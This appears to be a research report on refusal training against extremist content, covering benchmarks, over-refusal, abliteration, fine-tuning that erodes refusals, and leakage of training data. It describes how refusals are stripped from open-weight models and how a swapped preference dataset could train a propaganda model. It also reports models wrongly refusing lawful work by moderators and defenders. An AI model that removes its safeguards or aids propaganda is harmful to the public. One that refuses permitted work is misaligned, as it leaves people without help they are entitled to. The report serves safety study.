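| GAO | 4 chatbots | Persistent attempts over several hours | Information that could help an attack | All four chatbots |
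| CCDH | 10 chatbots | Scenarios with clues to violent intent | "Actionable assistance" | About 75% of responses |

A chatbot that does badly in one row could do well in another. Claude was among the safest models in both editions of the benchmark and in the CCDH tests, but it still gave the GAO's investigators information that could help an attack. Both results are possible because a model can refuse nearly every individual question and still comply after a user has tried for hours.

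None of the audits shows what any particular training contributed, because an audit of a chatbot tests all its safeguards together. The *International AI Safety Report* (2025) describes how developers layer these safeguards across training, deployment and monitoring. When two platforms removed parts of their chat histories, for example, the GAO's investigators couldn't tell whether the removals were safety measures or errors. Scripps News' *Generative AI can plan attacks, according to government report* reports that SpaceXAI, which runs Grok, claimed in its reply to the GAO to have improved "every layer" since the tests, including training, moderation and model configuration. Even if Grok did better in a repeat test, nobody outside the company could tell which change was responsible.

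Results for open-weight models are a little easier to interpret, because a tester can run the model without the developer's filters. But they still reflect the combined effect of all the developer's safety training, and no auditor has a copy of the same model made without the part of that training that used extremist material.

Developers have such copies, or can make them. They could put an outside organisation's questions to a model immediately before and after fine-tuning, with the filters switched off. Hadley told CBS News that his organisation can run its benchmark for $500, so cost should not be an obstacle. The organisation would have to keep some of its questions private, since a developer who trains on them can no longer use them to test for transfer. It would also need to add lawful questions, because a model that refused everything would get full marks on the current benchmark.

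## Checking that lawful requests still get answers

*The Refusal-Compliance Tradeoff* (Al Hasan and Biswas, 2026) audited 21 open-weight models and found that Falcon3-7B refused 9.5% of harmless requests that looked risky. What appears to be the same model did very well on Tech Against Terrorism's October benchmark, which was not designed to detect refusals of harmless requests. Every prompt in the July edition was harmful, according to the counterterrorism journal CTC Sentinel (2026).

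### Who needs an answer

Content moderators use models to classify, summarise and translate extremist posts. Historians, teachers and journalists quote propaganda to explain it. The GDELT Project's *How LLM Guardrails Often Prove Fatal To Breaking & Major Story News* argues that safeguards can't distinguish a newsroom summarising a false narrative from someone inventing one.

Prevention workers, who try to keep people out of violent movements, want more specific advice than guidebooks give them. *Copilot in service* (van der Vet and Malkki, 2025) put 50 prompts about evaluating prevention programmes to Microsoft's Copilot and found most of the answers accurate and relevant. But questions about evaluation contain little that could trigger a refusal. A youth worker who pastes in a recruitment message and asks how to respond is a harder case. So is someone leaving a movement, who may only have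 the movement's own language to describe their doubts.

Other people have no professional interest in extremism but use some of the same words as extremists, who borrow from religion and ordinary politics. In an example from Al Hasan and Biswas, a user expressed pride in being Jewish, and Llama 3 8B refused to respond on the grounds that a reply might seem discriminatory. Its successor, Llama 3.1 8B, refused 16% of the harmless prompts about Jewish people in one benchmark.

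### Learning the vocabulary instead of the purpose

Training on refusals can teach a model to react to a name, such as the Lake Party's, instead of to the user's purpose. Kim and Kim (2026), in *Refuse without Refusal*, found that stock refusal sentences make this worse. They fine-tuned several models on 1,024 ordinary instructions and 256 harmful requests, and varied only how they wrote the answers to the harmful requests. Some answers gave a standard apology and then a reason, while others gave only the reason. In another version, the reason named the specific act the user had asked about.

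| Answers used in training | Llama 3.1 8B: safe requests answered, % | Llama 3.1 8B: harmful requests answered, % | Mistral 7B: safe requests answered, % | Mistral 7B: harmful requests answered, % |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Apology and reason | 39 | 2 | 49 | 0 |
| Reason only | 71 | 6 | 75 | 6 |
| Reason naming the act | 80 | 5 | 83 | 8 |

The safe requests come from XSTest and the harmful ones from MaliciousInstruct. Kim and Kim's explanation is that an identical apology after every harmful request encourages the model to rely on surface cues. They describe safety as comparable across the versions, which was true on four sets of jailbreak-style requests. But Mistral went from answering none of the MaliciousInstruct requests to answering 8%, a rate a developer might not accept for requests about terrorism.

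The surface cues that trigger refusals go beyond individual words. *Defensive Refusal Bias* (Campbell, Kale and colleagues, 2026) examined 2,390 requests from students defending computer networks in a competition. The models, all from 2024, refused 12% of these lawful requests. They refused 31% of those containing words such as "exploit" and 11% of the rest. However, such words and claims to be authorised predicted individual refusals only slightly better than chance. A numerical representation of the whole prompt predicted them much better. The models seem to have learned to refuse prompts whose overall meaning is close to that of harmful requests, so a list of permitted words would not fix the problem.

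Testers can use paired requests to check whether a model has learned to distinguish requests by their purpose. A tester might pair a request for a Lake Party recruitment leaflet with a request to explain how such leaflets recruit people. A model that answers both offers no protection, but if it refuses both, it is probably reacting to what the requests have in common.

*FORTRESS* (Knight, Deshpande and colleagues, 2025) is a public benchmark of 500 pairs of harmful and lawful requests, and 132 of the pairs concern political violence and terrorism. *ROK-FORTRESS* (2026) extends the design to English and Korean, with topics that include terrorist recruitment. The lawful request can be rather easy, though. In one FORTRESS pair, the harmful request is to replay a famous robbery against modern security systems, and the lawful one is just to describe what happened. A model could pass that pair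 and still refuse to translate an extremist leaflet for a court.

### How current models score

Across the 21 models that Al Hasan and Biswas tested, the rate of refusing harmless requests had almost no correlation with the rate of answering harmful ones (r = −0.03). Airavata, an Indian model, did badly on both, refusing 41% of harmless requests and giving unsafe answers to 12% of harmful ones. Qwen 2.5 7B did well on both, with rates below 1%. A model can therefore be safe without refusing many harmless requests, but because different companies trained these models in different ways, the results don't show that a developer can add refusals to a given model without making it refuse more harmless requests.

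Scale AI's *Fortress*, the leaderboard for Knight and colleagues' benchmark, shows the trade-off more clearly. Claude 3.5 Sonnet, from 2024, refused 21% of the lawful requests and had a risk score of 13 out of 100, where lower is safer. Claude Sonnet 4, from 2025, refused only 5%, but its risk score was 24. These figures combine results for terrorism with those for chemical weapons, fraud and other subjects.

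Newer models do much better on general tests. In *Door-in-the-Face Requests and Refusal Behaviour in Large Language Models*, Jordan (2026) ran six commercial models on established over-refusal benchmarks and found the benchmarks nearly saturated, with few wrongful refusals left to detect. Jordan also took 265 refused requests for usable material, such as instructions, and rewrote them as requests for an explanation of the same topic. The models then consistently answered all but two. This suggests that refusals in recent models depend largely on what the user wants to obtain and less on the topic.

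A model that rarely refuses lawful requests on average can still refuse far too many in one subject. In *RefusalBench* (2026), a test of biology requests, Claude Opus 4.7 refused 92% of the harmless ones, but there were only 12 of these, each asked five times. In *GlobeBench* (2026), which asks models to simulate computer environments and other settings, Claude Opus 5.5 refused 41% of items, nearly all under restrictions on cybersecurity content. The developer's restrictions may operate outside the model, so studies of fine-tuning should record blocks by filters separately, as Jordan did.

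Ordinary tests of ability can also miss unnecessary refusals. *Beyond the Prompt* (2026) reports that two jailbreak defences caused refusals on fewer than 1% of science, mathematics and programming questions, but raised refusals on XSTest by 8 and 16 percentage points.

The closest evidence on extremist posts comes from *Analyzing Bias in False Refusal Behavior of Large Language Models* (Im, Yuan and Färber, 2026). The study asked nine models to rewrite hateful posts, keeping the meaning but removing the abuse. Refusal rates ranged from 3% to 32%, depending on the model and the dataset. These rates include responses that completed the task but added unwanted moral advice, so the share of requests that got no answer is lower.

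Im and colleagues also found that, relative to their share of all posts, posts about nationality were overrepresented among the refusals by 63%, those about religion by 49% and those about political ideology by 36%. Extremist propaganda is mostly about these three subjects, so moderators who work on it may well see higher refusal rates than the averages.

To measure wrongful refusals in its own model, a developer will need many more lawful requests than the public sets contain. If training raised their rate from 2% to 5%, refusals on the 132 lawful FORTRESS requests about political violence and terrorism would rise from about three to seven, which could easily be chance. With 1,000 requests, they would rise from 20 to 50.

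### A worked trade-off

Suppose a chatbot receives 1,000,000 requests about extremism, of which 1% are malicious. Suppose also that new training raises the share of malicious requests it refuses from 90% to 97%, and the share of lawful requests it refuses from 2% to 5%.

| | Before | After | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Malicious requests refused, out of 10,000 | 9,000 | 9,700 | +700 |
| Lawful requests refused, out of 990,000 | 19,800 | 49,500 | +29,700 |
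| Malicious requests as a share of all refusals | 31% | 16% | −15 points |

The training turns away about 42 more lawful requests for each additional malicious one it stops. These counts do not settle whether it is worthwhile, because the two kinds of error do different amounts of harm. On these numbers, the training does more good than harm only if

harm from one missed malicious request > 42 × harm from one lost lawful request

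The left side could be thousands of times larger than the right for help with a bombing, but it may be smaller for a slogan that the user could have written in five minutes.

The threshold also depends heavily on how common malicious requests are, which a developer can only estimate. For each additional malicious request it refused, the trained model would refuse about four additional lawful ones if malicious requests made up 10% of the total, and 428 if they made up 0.1%.

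Users can also try again. If each attempt had an independent chance of success, a malicious user who asked ten times would get at least one answer 65% of the time before the training and 26% afterwards. Real attempts are not independent, but the refusal rate on first attempts clearly overstates the protection. Lawful users can rephrase as well, so some of the 29,700 would still get an answer after losing about a minute, though a moderator who meets refusals all day would lose much more time.

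### When to prefer a wrongful refusal

The case for refusing more readily is that a harmful answer can do more damage than an unnecessary refusal. A historian who gets no answer can use a library, while an attack can't be undone, and one persuasive text can reach thousands of readers. GIFCT's working group warns that reducing refusals may expose models to determined bad actors. Jonathan Hall, who reviews Britain's terrorism legislation, says in Index on Censorship's *The ethics of AI-generated content and who (or what) is responsible* (2025) that people talk to chatbots in their bedrooms, where nobody else can disagree with the answer. A chatbot that promotes terrorism therefore meets less opposition than a public speaker would.

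The case against broad refusals starts with people's growing use of chatbots for information. Jordi Calvet-Bademunt, a free-speech researcher, told Index on Censorship that heavy restrictions reduce the range of perspectives a user can get, even if nobody else sees the answer. Models can also refuse because a topic is politically sensitive. *Longitudinal Monitoring of LLM Content Moderation of Social Issues* (2025) reports that DeepSeek often refused English prompts about freedom of speech and liberalism in China. A model trained to refuse broadly would be useful to a government that calls its critics extremists.

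Broad refusals may also hamper prevention more than they hamper terrorists. Campbell and colleagues point out that attackers can choose models without safeguards, while defenders often have to use the models their employers approve. A moderation team is probably at the same disadvantage against the propagandists it monitors.

A developer can accept different rates of wrongful refusal for different tasks. A person who asks a model to classify or summarise an extremist leaflet already has the leaflet, so wrongly helping them adds little danger, which is a good reason to tolerate very few wrongful refusals. Someone who asks for a new leaflet gains something they didn't have if the model helps, so a developer can reasonably accept more wrongful refusals there. Translation is harder to place, because courts and moderators use it but it also gives propaganda a new audience.

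### Remedies and their costs

Graded labels let a developer refuse the most severe requests without also refusing every sympathetic or angry remark. XGUARD's scale separates speech that its creators consider protected from explicit propaganda. But the grades depend on context. In the examples Abishethvarman and colleagues gave their grading model, a remark that the government's handling of something was suspicious was level 1, and a call to join a resistance and bring down a regime was level 4. An opposition newspaper might print the first, and exiles from a dictatorship might write the second. Annotators need to know which regime is meant, and finding out takes time and local knowledge.

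López-Ávila and colleagues generated training data from 18 types of lawful request that look dangerous, including satire, political metaphor, historical discussion and neutral questions about religion. They kept a request only if the model being trained gave a verified helpful answer. This keeps bad answers out of the data, but it also discards the lawful requests that the model wrongly refuses, which it most needs to learn from. People could write answers to those requests, but that would cost more.

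Partial answers, like OpenAI's safe-completions, may satisfy a student who wants an explanation, but not a court translator, who needs every sentence. They also make testing harder, because a score that only separates refusals from answers doesn't show which responses were partial. *Are LLMs Good Safety Agents or a Propaganda Engine?* (2025) adds categories for partial refusals and for irrelevant or nonsensical output.

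Verified access means checking who a user is outside the conversation and giving approved users a version that refuses less. This is attractive because claims made inside a conversation are poor evidence, and a model that relies on them can help with harmful requests or refuse lawful ones. In the Tech Against Terrorism pilot, claiming to do research made models more likely to help with harmful requests. In Campbell and colleagues' data, lawful users who said they were authorised were refused more often than those who did not, 22% against 12%. When the researchers resubmitted the refused requests without those claims, the rate fell to 14%.

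Checking identities costs money and creates a list of people who work with extremist material, which could endanger some of them. The checks also favour people with a recognised employer over freelance journalists, and someone leaving a violent movement is unlikely to register. Approved accounts can be stolen. Developers also cannot verify who downloads an open-weight model, so a version with fewer refusals would have to stay on the developer's own servers.

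Clarifying the rules on legitimate use would take less work. *Regulatory gray areas of LLM Terms* (2026) compares the terms of service of Anthropic, DeepSeek, Google, OpenAI and xAI, and finds uncertainty about legitimate uses in security research, computational social science and psychology. A researcher who can't tell whether a provider permits a study of propaganda may abandon it before the model refuses anything, and tests of refusals would miss that loss.

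## Whether the refusals survive later changes to the model

Anyone who downloads an open-weight model can train it further or edit its parameters. Many companies do this only to adapt the model to their own work, while some people do it to remove the refusals. Refusals that worked at release can disappear in either case.

### Why willingness changes more than ability

Refusal training barely penalises a model for keeping the ability to write propaganda. The SFT loss falls as the refusal becomes more probable, whatever the model would otherwise have written, so the training can succeed and leave that ability intact.

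DPO's loss depends on the leaflet only through the probability of the whole text. Suppose training makes the leaflet's first token 500 times less probable and changes nothing after it. The whole leaflet is then also 500 times less probable, and with β at 0.1 the loss falls from 0.69 to 0.43, even if the refusal is no more likely than before. ORPO averages over the tokens, so the same change to a 500-token leaflet would lower the average, P, by only about 1%. Lowering P much further requires making the text less probable throughout. This might change the model more deeply, but Jose and colleagues, who got their best results with ORPO, did not test whether the effect lasts.

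Measurements on general safety training support this distinction between willingness and ability. In *An Embarrassingly Simple Defense Against LLM Abliteration Attacks*, Abu Shairah, Hammoud and colleagues (2025) cite a 2024 finding that safety training mainly affects the first few tokens of a response. They also altered three small chat models to weaken their refusals. The models had refused 93% to 100% of 550 harmful questions, and afterwards they refused 14% to 21%. Their scores on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of knowledge and reasoning, fell by less than two percentage points, and a judge still rated all their responses as coherent.

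The 550 questions covered many kinds of harm, and a single alteration to each model removed most of its refusals. Such an alteration would probably also remove refusals learned from an extremist dataset, unless the training had somehow made them work differently.

### Altered models in the October benchmark

Tech Against Terrorism's October 2026 edition included 13 open-weight models altered in this way, a process known as abliteration. All 13 failed, according to The National. ČT24 (2026) reports that their average response rate was between 87% and 92%. It is not clear what this range covers, but it may be the variation across users' stated purposes. Infobae's *Un informe revela que solo 2 de 134 modelos de IA superaron* (2026) explains that the testers made each of more than 200 requests three times, as a declared terrorist, as someone engaged in clandestine activity and as a safety researcher.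 This fits the total of 627 questions (3 × 209).

On that reading, the stated purpose changed the altered models' response rate by at most five percentage points. For standard models, the gap between users who said they were terrorists and users who said they were researchers was 15 points. The altered models would have almost stopped treating the two differently.

CBS News reports that Llama 3.1 8B scored 97 out of 100 before it was altered and about 3 afterwards. Asked how to radicalise someone, the original suggested speaking to a mental health professional, while the altered version gave 14 points of advice. A developer who had raised the original's score from 90 to 97 would have gained no protection against people using the altered copy.

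Little of the coverage concerns propaganda, but one case is relevant. Over the summer, Tech Against Terrorism ran an altered copy of an Alibaba model on a laptop, and it wrote a tribute to a named terrorist when asked. LBC describes what may be the same copy, which a self-described National Socialist had given a persona and offered as a paid chatbot. CBS News reports that, apart from one extremist chatbot, Tech Against Terrorism found no evidence that terrorists or extremist groups were using the models. This presumably refers only to altered models, since by July the group had already counted more than 30 public cases of AI assisting in terrorism, violent extremism or mass violence.

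The benchmark also measures whether a model provides what the user asked for, not whether a person could act on it. Similarly, a response rate of 90% doesn't show whether anyone would find a leaflet written by the model persuasive.

### How quickly altered copies appear

Infobae, citing Wired, reports that an altered copy of a model now appears, on average, less than three days after the model's release, down from over 24 days in 2024. CBS News also reports an average of less than three days for popular open-weight models. In the Alibaba case, copies advertised as altered appeared within a day.

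The fall in the average delay is probably real but may be exaggerated, because the average includes only models that somebody has already altered. An altered copy that took 60 days to appear raises the average for 2024, but a model released last month is too recent to have such a copy. The delay also depends on how many people are trying to alter a model, so a shorter delay doesn't prove that newer refusals are weaker.

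The number of altered models in circulation is also uncertain. CBS News reports that in late September one public site hosted more than 29,000 repositories advertising models as uncensored or without safeguards. Some of these will be duplicates, and the label doesn't prove that a model's safeguards are gone. People also have lawful reasons to want such models. Yacine Jernite of Hugging Face told CBS News that "abliterated" should not be equated with "harmful", because refusals can also block useful work. When Hugging Face investigated the hacking of its own servers, advanced closed models mistook the investigation for an attack and refused to help, so the company used Chinese open-weight models instead. A moderator whose model keeps refusing to translate propaganda might also switch models.

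### Losing refusals by accident

Refusals can also weaken unintentionally. Abu Shairah and colleagues cite two attempted remedies from 2024. One restored safety lost through harmless fine-tuning by adding a correction to the model's parameters, and the other changed the training objective to limit how much safety was lost.

The problem persists in newer experiments, including the 2025 case of GPT-4o mini and the 2026 scam experiment by Kanaan and colleagues. In the scam experiment, 249 harmless examples were enough to remove most of what little caution the two control models had. This doesn't show how far the refusal rate would fall in a model that refuses 97% of extremist requests.

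Refusals seem to weaken because the later training data contains none. If every example shows the model doing as it was asked, the loss doesn't penalise the model for refusing less, and training can wear refusals down. Keeping some refusals in the mixture helps a good deal, as it did when Kanaan and colleagues added an equal number of false notices paired with refusals. Abu Shairah and colleagues trained three models on 5,711 ordinary instructions and 4,289 refusals. All three then refused every harmful test question, although two had previously refused only 93% or 94%.

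These mixtures were 50% and 43% refusals, far more than a company is likely to include when it fine-tunes a model on its customer service records. Nobody has established the smallest share that would protect refusals of extremist requests. A developer could find out by fine-tuning copies of a model on the same ordinary data, each with a different share of extremist requests paired with refusals, and testing them all on the same new requests.

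The October benchmark may contain useful evidence. According to ČT24, it covered 13 models fine-tuned for specific domains, separately from the 13 with altered safeguards. If Tech Against Terrorism compared each domain-specific model with the model it was made from, the difference would show how much protection models lose through ordinary fine-tuning. The press coverage gives no results for the domain-specific models.

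Anyone who fine-tunes a model later should retest whether it refuses extremist requests, using enough requests to detect a drop of a few percentage points in the refusal rate, and have someone read a sample of the answers.

### Longer, reasoned refusals

Abu Shairah and colleagues tested a defence against deliberate changes that remove a model's refusals. They suspected that ordinary refusals are easy to remove because they are short and alike, which concentrates the refusal behaviour in one small part of the model's computation. Longer and more varied refusals might spread that behaviour out, so that removing it would also damage other abilities.

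The researchers took 4,289 harmful requests from four existing datasets and had GPT-4o write an extended refusal to each. Each refusal began with a neutral overview of the topic, then declined explicitly and gave a short ethical reason. Asked to write a Lake Party recruitment leaflet, the model would explain what the party is, decline to write the leaflet and say why. The training data also included ordinary instructions from a public dataset to preserve the model's usefulness. After training, the researchers altered each model in several ways and reported the version that lost the most refusals while keeping at least 70% of its responses coherent.

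| Model | Refusals used | Harmful requests refused, before → after alteration, % | MMLU, before → after, % | Coherent responses after, % |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B | Original | 100 → 20.7 | 47.5 → 46.8 | 100 |
| Llama 2 7B | Extended | 100 → 92.7 | 46.4 → 41.8 | 89.1 |
| Qwen2.5 3B | Original | 93.1 → 15.1 | 65.6 → 64.0 | 100 |
| Qwen2.5 3B | Extended | 100 → 90.9 | 65.0 → 64.5 | 98.7 |
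| Qwen2.5 1.5B | Original | 93.8 → 13.6 | 60.9 → 59.6 | 100 |
| Qwen2.5 1.5B | Extended | 100 → 96.7 | 59.6 → 54.4 | 96.2 |

Refusal rates fell by at most 9.1 percentage points in the models with extended refusals, compared with 78 to 80 in the originals. Incoherent answers may have made the result look slightly better, because the judge classed responses as safe or unsafe and gibberish is usually safe. But even if every incoherent answer from the altered Llama 2 with extended refusals was counted as a refusal, the model still properly refused about 82% of the requests, four times as many as the altered original.

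The training itself reduced general ability only slightly. MMLU scores fell by between 0.6 and 1.3 points. Perplexity, which measures how badly a model predicts ordinary text, rose by 10% to 18%. The later alteration did more damage, as the researchers had hoped. Llama 2 and the smaller Qwen model each lost about five points on MMLU, and the smaller Qwen's perplexity nearly doubled. Among the alterations they tried, those that removed more refusals also did more harm to the model's other abilities.

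This damage could be useful against propaganda, since a model that writes badly produces weak propaganda. But defenders can't rely on it, because the alteration barely damaged the larger Qwen model.

The effect is better established than its explanation. Abu Shairah and colleagues measured the distance between each model's internal representations of harmful and harmless requests. Alteration reduced this distance much less in the models with extended refusals, and they conclude that the preserved distance explains the surviving refusals. However, distance alone can't account for the Llama 2 results. After alteration, the distance was 83 for the original model and 61 for the extended-refusal model, yet the extended-refusal model refused more than four times as often.

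The researchers also compared their trained models with the original ones, not with controls trained on the same 4,289 requests with short refusals. Some of the benefit may therefore come from the extra safety training rather than the length of the refusals. Training three more small models as controls would settle this.

The main experiments cover one family of alterations. They do not test further fine-tuning on harmful examples, or on harmless ones, which is how most refusals are lost by accident. They also do not test an opponent who knows about the defence and adapts to it. The largest model had seven billion parameters, and Llama 2 dates from 2023. The harmful questions were general, and MMLU doesn't measure whether a model has started to refuse historians' requests. This matters because the extended refusals still contain a stock apology, and Kim and Kim found that such apologies make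 models refuse more lawful requests.

Even so, a developer who already plans to write refusals for an extremist dataset has some reason to make them longer. The neutral overview in these refusals needs care, because a model that introduces a movement by repeating its grievances gives the user part of what they wanted.

### Taking the text out of pretraining

Tech Against Terrorism appears to recommend a different approach, filtering the pretraining data. If a model never learns something, there is no hidden ability for a later change to restore. The press accounts cite no experiment behind the recommendation, but the reasoning is strong for some subjects. A dangerous technical procedure depends on specific facts, and if few documents contain them, removing those documents could leave a gap in the model's knowledge.

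Propaganda depends much less on rare facts, and ordinary speeches and advertisements contain most of its elements. Filtering the training data would mainly remove a movement's own vocabulary, its slogans and the names of its heroes. Propaganda that the model wrote for the movement might then sound less authentic. That is some protection, particularly when the movement is small and few other people write about it. But a user who wants a leaflet for the movement probably knows the slogans already.

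Filtering extremist content out of the pretraining data would weaken the defence. A model that has never been trained on a coded slogan can't recognise it in a request or explain it to a moderator. News reports and academic studies would preserve some of this knowledge if the filter left them in, but automatic labelling often mistakes reporting for propaganda. The developer could partly make up for the loss by fine-tuning the filtered model on labelled extremist requests, which could teach it the slogans together with the refusals.

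In a 2025 experiment by Li and colleagues, including some 4chan text in pretraining made a small model easier to steer away from toxicity. Extremist and hateful texts made up perhaps 0.05% of documents in ordinary web data, but the smallest amount of 4chan text they added was 5%, a hundred times as much. Their results therefore don't show whether filtering out those texts would help or hurt.

These results also don't show whether the refusals last, because the benefit depended on steering. Testing that would require pretraining two models that differ only in whether extremist text was filtered out, giving both the same refusal training, and comparing what they write once the refusals are gone. Human readers should judge how authentic and persuasive the writing is. If they can't tell the two models' writing apart, filtering has done little against propaganda, even if it works well for weapons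 information.

### Hosted models and open-weight models

When the developer runs the model on its own servers, users can't edit the parameters. If refusals weaken after an update, the developer can restore the earlier version. If customers are allowed to fine-tune the model, the developer can test each customer's version before deploying it and reject any that have lost their refusals.

A hosted model can also have filters around it. The *International AI Safety Report* describes this layering as a way to limit the effect when one safeguard fails. Suppose a model refuses 90% of malicious requests and a filter stops 80% of the harmful answers it still gives. If the two fail independently, 2% of malicious requests succeed. If an update removes all the refusals, 20% succeed, compared with 100% if there were no filter. In practice the failures will overlap, especially if the developer trained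 the model and the filter on the same labelled material, because both may then miss the same new slogan.

CBS News reports that open-weight and closed models scored similarly on the October benchmark before anyone altered them. They differ after release, because the developer of an open-weight model can publish a corrected version but can't recall the old one or make anyone update. A company that runs the model for its own customers may add filters, but the developer can't control whether it does, and the man selling the extremist chatbot had no reason to add any.

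Refusal training is still useful in an open-weight model. Most people will run the version the developer published, and its refusals stop it from producing propaganda for a curious teenager or a careless business. Anyone who wants extremist text has to find an altered copy, although this takes little effort if one appears within three days.

Tech Against Terrorism's proposals aim to make a model's safeguards harder to remove. Developers would measure how hard they are to remove, publish the result, and release the model first to accredited users for independent testing. The National quotes a further proposal that hosting sites keep altered copies that fail an independent test out of search and recommendations, and verify the identity of people who want access to them. None of these measures would affect copies that people have already downloaded.

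To test whether the effects of training on extremist material last, a developer would need to compare two versions of the model, one with that training and one without. The developer would remove the refusals from both in a secure setting, then give both the same requests for propaganda. If the two comply equally often and write equally well, the extremist dataset has added nothing that survives the removal. A developer who plans to publish the model's parameters should know whether the training has a lasting effect before taking on the risks of collecting and storing the data.

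## How the dataset or the trained model can leak extremist material

A refusal-training project can leak extremist material if someone steals the dataset files, the trained model reproduces passages from them, or researchers print examples in a paper. Theft is the worst case because the files contain the complete texts and their labels.

### What a thief could do with the files

In 2019 OpenAI gave outside researchers access to GPT-2, an early language model, while it decided whether to publish the largest version. Three of them, from the Center on Terrorism, Extremism, and Counterterrorism at the Middlebury Institute in California, assembled four collections of ideological writing (right-wing extremist, Islamist, anarchist and Marxist-Leninist), fine-tuned a copy of GPT-2 on each, and generated about 50 texts from each copy. *Release Strategies and the Social Impacts of Language Models*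 (Solaiman, Brundage and colleagues, 2019) reports the findings.

The generated texts mostly matched the ideology of their collection and used its vocabulary. One clustering method separated them cleanly by ideology, though a second produced no clear right-wing topic. Grover, a detector of machine-written news, detected fewer of these texts than of ordinary GPT-2 output, but the sample was small.

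The models were unreliable. The right-wing one produced several lines attacking Christianity before returning to its usual target, and a published sample from the anarchist one is a discussion of income inequality that could have appeared in a newspaper. *The Radicalization Risks of GPT-3 and Advanced Neural Language Models* (2020) added two practical limits: fine-tuning took hours without the best computers, and a model trained on one ideology could not easily be switched to another. The first is a weak deterrent. The second matters more for a refusal dataset, because the ideology labels that help a developer check its balance would also let a thief pick out the material for the ideology they wanted.

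The Middlebury team planned a survey to test whether experts could tell such texts from real ones, but had not run it when OpenAI published the report. Baele, Naserian and Katz later ran a similar survey for *Is AI-Generated Extremism Credible?* (2025). They fine-tuned a model to imitate Islamic State's magazines and posts from incel forums (online communities of men who blame women for their lack of relationships). They then showed the model's output, mixed with genuine texts, to academics who had published research on this kind of language.

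Baele reports in a guide for CREST, a British research centre on security threats, that when the experts did not know that any of the texts were machine-written, they attributed the fake Islamic State paragraphs to Islamic State in 87% of their judgements. The rate for genuine paragraphs was 86%. When they knew that some texts were machine-written, they were only slightly better than chance at telling the fake paragraphs from the genuine ones, and had little confidence in their answers.

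A person worked with the model to produce these short texts. Much of the raw output was junk, and most of the rest became credible only after a specialist had corrected small mistakes, such as places that did not fit the story. Longer texts needed more correction. The 87% therefore does not measure how often the model succeeds without human help. Texts that look genuine to an academic also may not persuade anyone.

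Baele also notes that a larger training collection would reduce the amount of junk. This is the most direct reason to worry about a stolen refusal dataset, because a developer with money and specialist staff could gather far more propaganda than a small research team could.

The people who have trained models on extremist text so far did not need a developer's dataset. Yannic Kilcher, the Middlebury team, and Baele and colleagues all worked from the movements' own output. In 2022 Kilcher, an AI developer and YouTuber, trained a model on three years of posts from 4chan's politics board and used a bot to post tens of thousands of new messages there. The board's users took a long time to work out what was happening, according to Baele's handbook chapter *Generative Artificial Intelligence*.

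None of these cases involved a safety dataset that someone had repurposed to cause harm. That risk is an inference from how the training works. Swapping the preferred and rejected answers in a preference dataset turns it into training data for propaganda. A dataset of requests and refusals is much less useful to a thief, who would have to supply the harmful answers.

It is unclear whether anyone has leaked a refusal dataset built from extremist material. The largest developers do not disclose whether they have one, so a theft might never become public.

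### What counts as memorisation

Language models can reproduce some of the text they were trained on. Cooper (2026), in *Playing Whack-a-Mole with misconceptions about memorization, extraction, and copyright*, distinguishes memorisation from extraction, which people often confuse. A model has memorised a text if its parameters hold that text in some form. Extraction happens when the model writes the text out. A model can memorise an extremist leaflet that nobody ever manages to extract.

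Extracting a passage from a model is the usual evidence that the model has memorised it, but only if the match is long enough. The standard in the field is at least 50 tokens, or about 37 English words, copied exactly or almost exactly. Suppose, for illustration, that a model writes good English but has never seen the passage, and that it gives each correct next token a probability of 0.5. It would produce five given tokens in a row once in 32 attempts, and 50 about once in a quadrillion. A model that has memorised the passage might give each token a probability of 0.99, and would then produce all 50 in about 60% of attempts.

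Slogans are far shorter than this. A model that repeats a six-word slogan may have learned it from many news reports, so the repetition does not show that the refusal dataset has leaked. However, the standard is for proving a leak and does not measure harm, since a 20-word threat can be harmful wherever the model learned it.

Cooper's paper mainly attacks *Alignment Whack-a-Mole*, which reported that fine-tuned models could reproduce as much as 85% to 90% of a copyrighted book. That figure counted matches of only five words. The researchers generated roughly 100 times as much text as the book contained, using prompts with detailed summaries that often included the book's own phrases. Cooper objects that they ran no control to show how many matches would turn up anyway, but accepts the longest matches, some of them hundreds of words, as genuine.

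Developers who test a model for leaked propaganda could easily count text as leaked when it isn't. Propaganda is repetitive, so short matches will be common, and a request to translate a leaflet already contains the leaflet. A good control is a copy of the model that wasn't trained on the extremist dataset. If both versions reproduce a passage, it probably came from pretraining or from the prompt.

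Cooper also accepts that fine-tuning on new data can bring out text a model memorised earlier. Other researchers have extracted pieces of *New York Times* articles from ChatGPT after fine-tuning it. Later fine-tuning of a model trained on extremist material could therefore weaken its refusals and expose memorised propaganda at the same time. Nobody appears to have tested this with extremist text.

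### How the data format changes the risk

The material a thief would find in the files can be very different from what the model is likely to reproduce. The table compares the main formats. The leak risks in the last column are inferred from what each format contains and how the training works, because the recovery experiments below did not use extremist data.

| Format | Extremist text in the files | What the training favours | Where the main risk lies |
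|---|---|---|---|
| Plain request with a refusal | Usually none | The refusal | Low for both files and model |
| Request with a pasted text, and a refusal | The pasted text | The refusal, if the developer masks the request | Files, and the model if the mask is missing |
| Preference pair | A complete rejected text | The preferred response | Files |
| Request with a mildly extremist answer left in as the target | The answer | That answer | Files and model |
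| Filter training data | Many texts, with labels | The correct label | Files |

The fourth row describes part of XGUARD's training, which kept answers sympathetic to extremists as targets. Training on these answers directly rewards memorising them. Jose and colleagues' preferred articles pose a milder version of this risk, since up to 8% of them may have been propagandistic and the model was trained on them 30 times.

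*Rethinking DPO* (2025) confirms that DPO makes the rejected text less probable, so preference training gives some protection against leaking it. But a model that memorised a well-known manifesto in pretraining might only become less likely to start reciting it, while still storing the later passages.

Some evidence suggests that preference methods memorise their data more than older methods do. *Measuring memorization in RLHF for code completion* (2024) compares reinforcement learning from human feedback with IPO, which, like its close relative DPO, trains directly on pairs. With IPO, two sizes of Google's Gemma model memorised 18.2% and 19.5% of one set of programming examples, against 0.9% with reinforcement learning. On another set the figures were 0.6% and zero, so the choice of data mattered at least as much as the method. These rates would be alarming for extremist material only if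 they applied to the rejected text, which training makes the model less likely to produce. If they reflect the preferred text, a developer who uses refusals as the preferred responses has little to worry about, because the model will memorise refusals.

Memorisation can also reveal that a text was in the dataset without revealing the text itself. *Exposing Privacy Gaps* (2024) argues on theoretical grounds that DPO overfits its preference data more than a common form of reinforcement learning does, which makes it easier to infer whether a particular example was used. An extremist group might in principle learn which of its leaflets a developer had collected. This would be a less serious leak than the leaflets themselves, but it could help the group choose material that the developer had missed.

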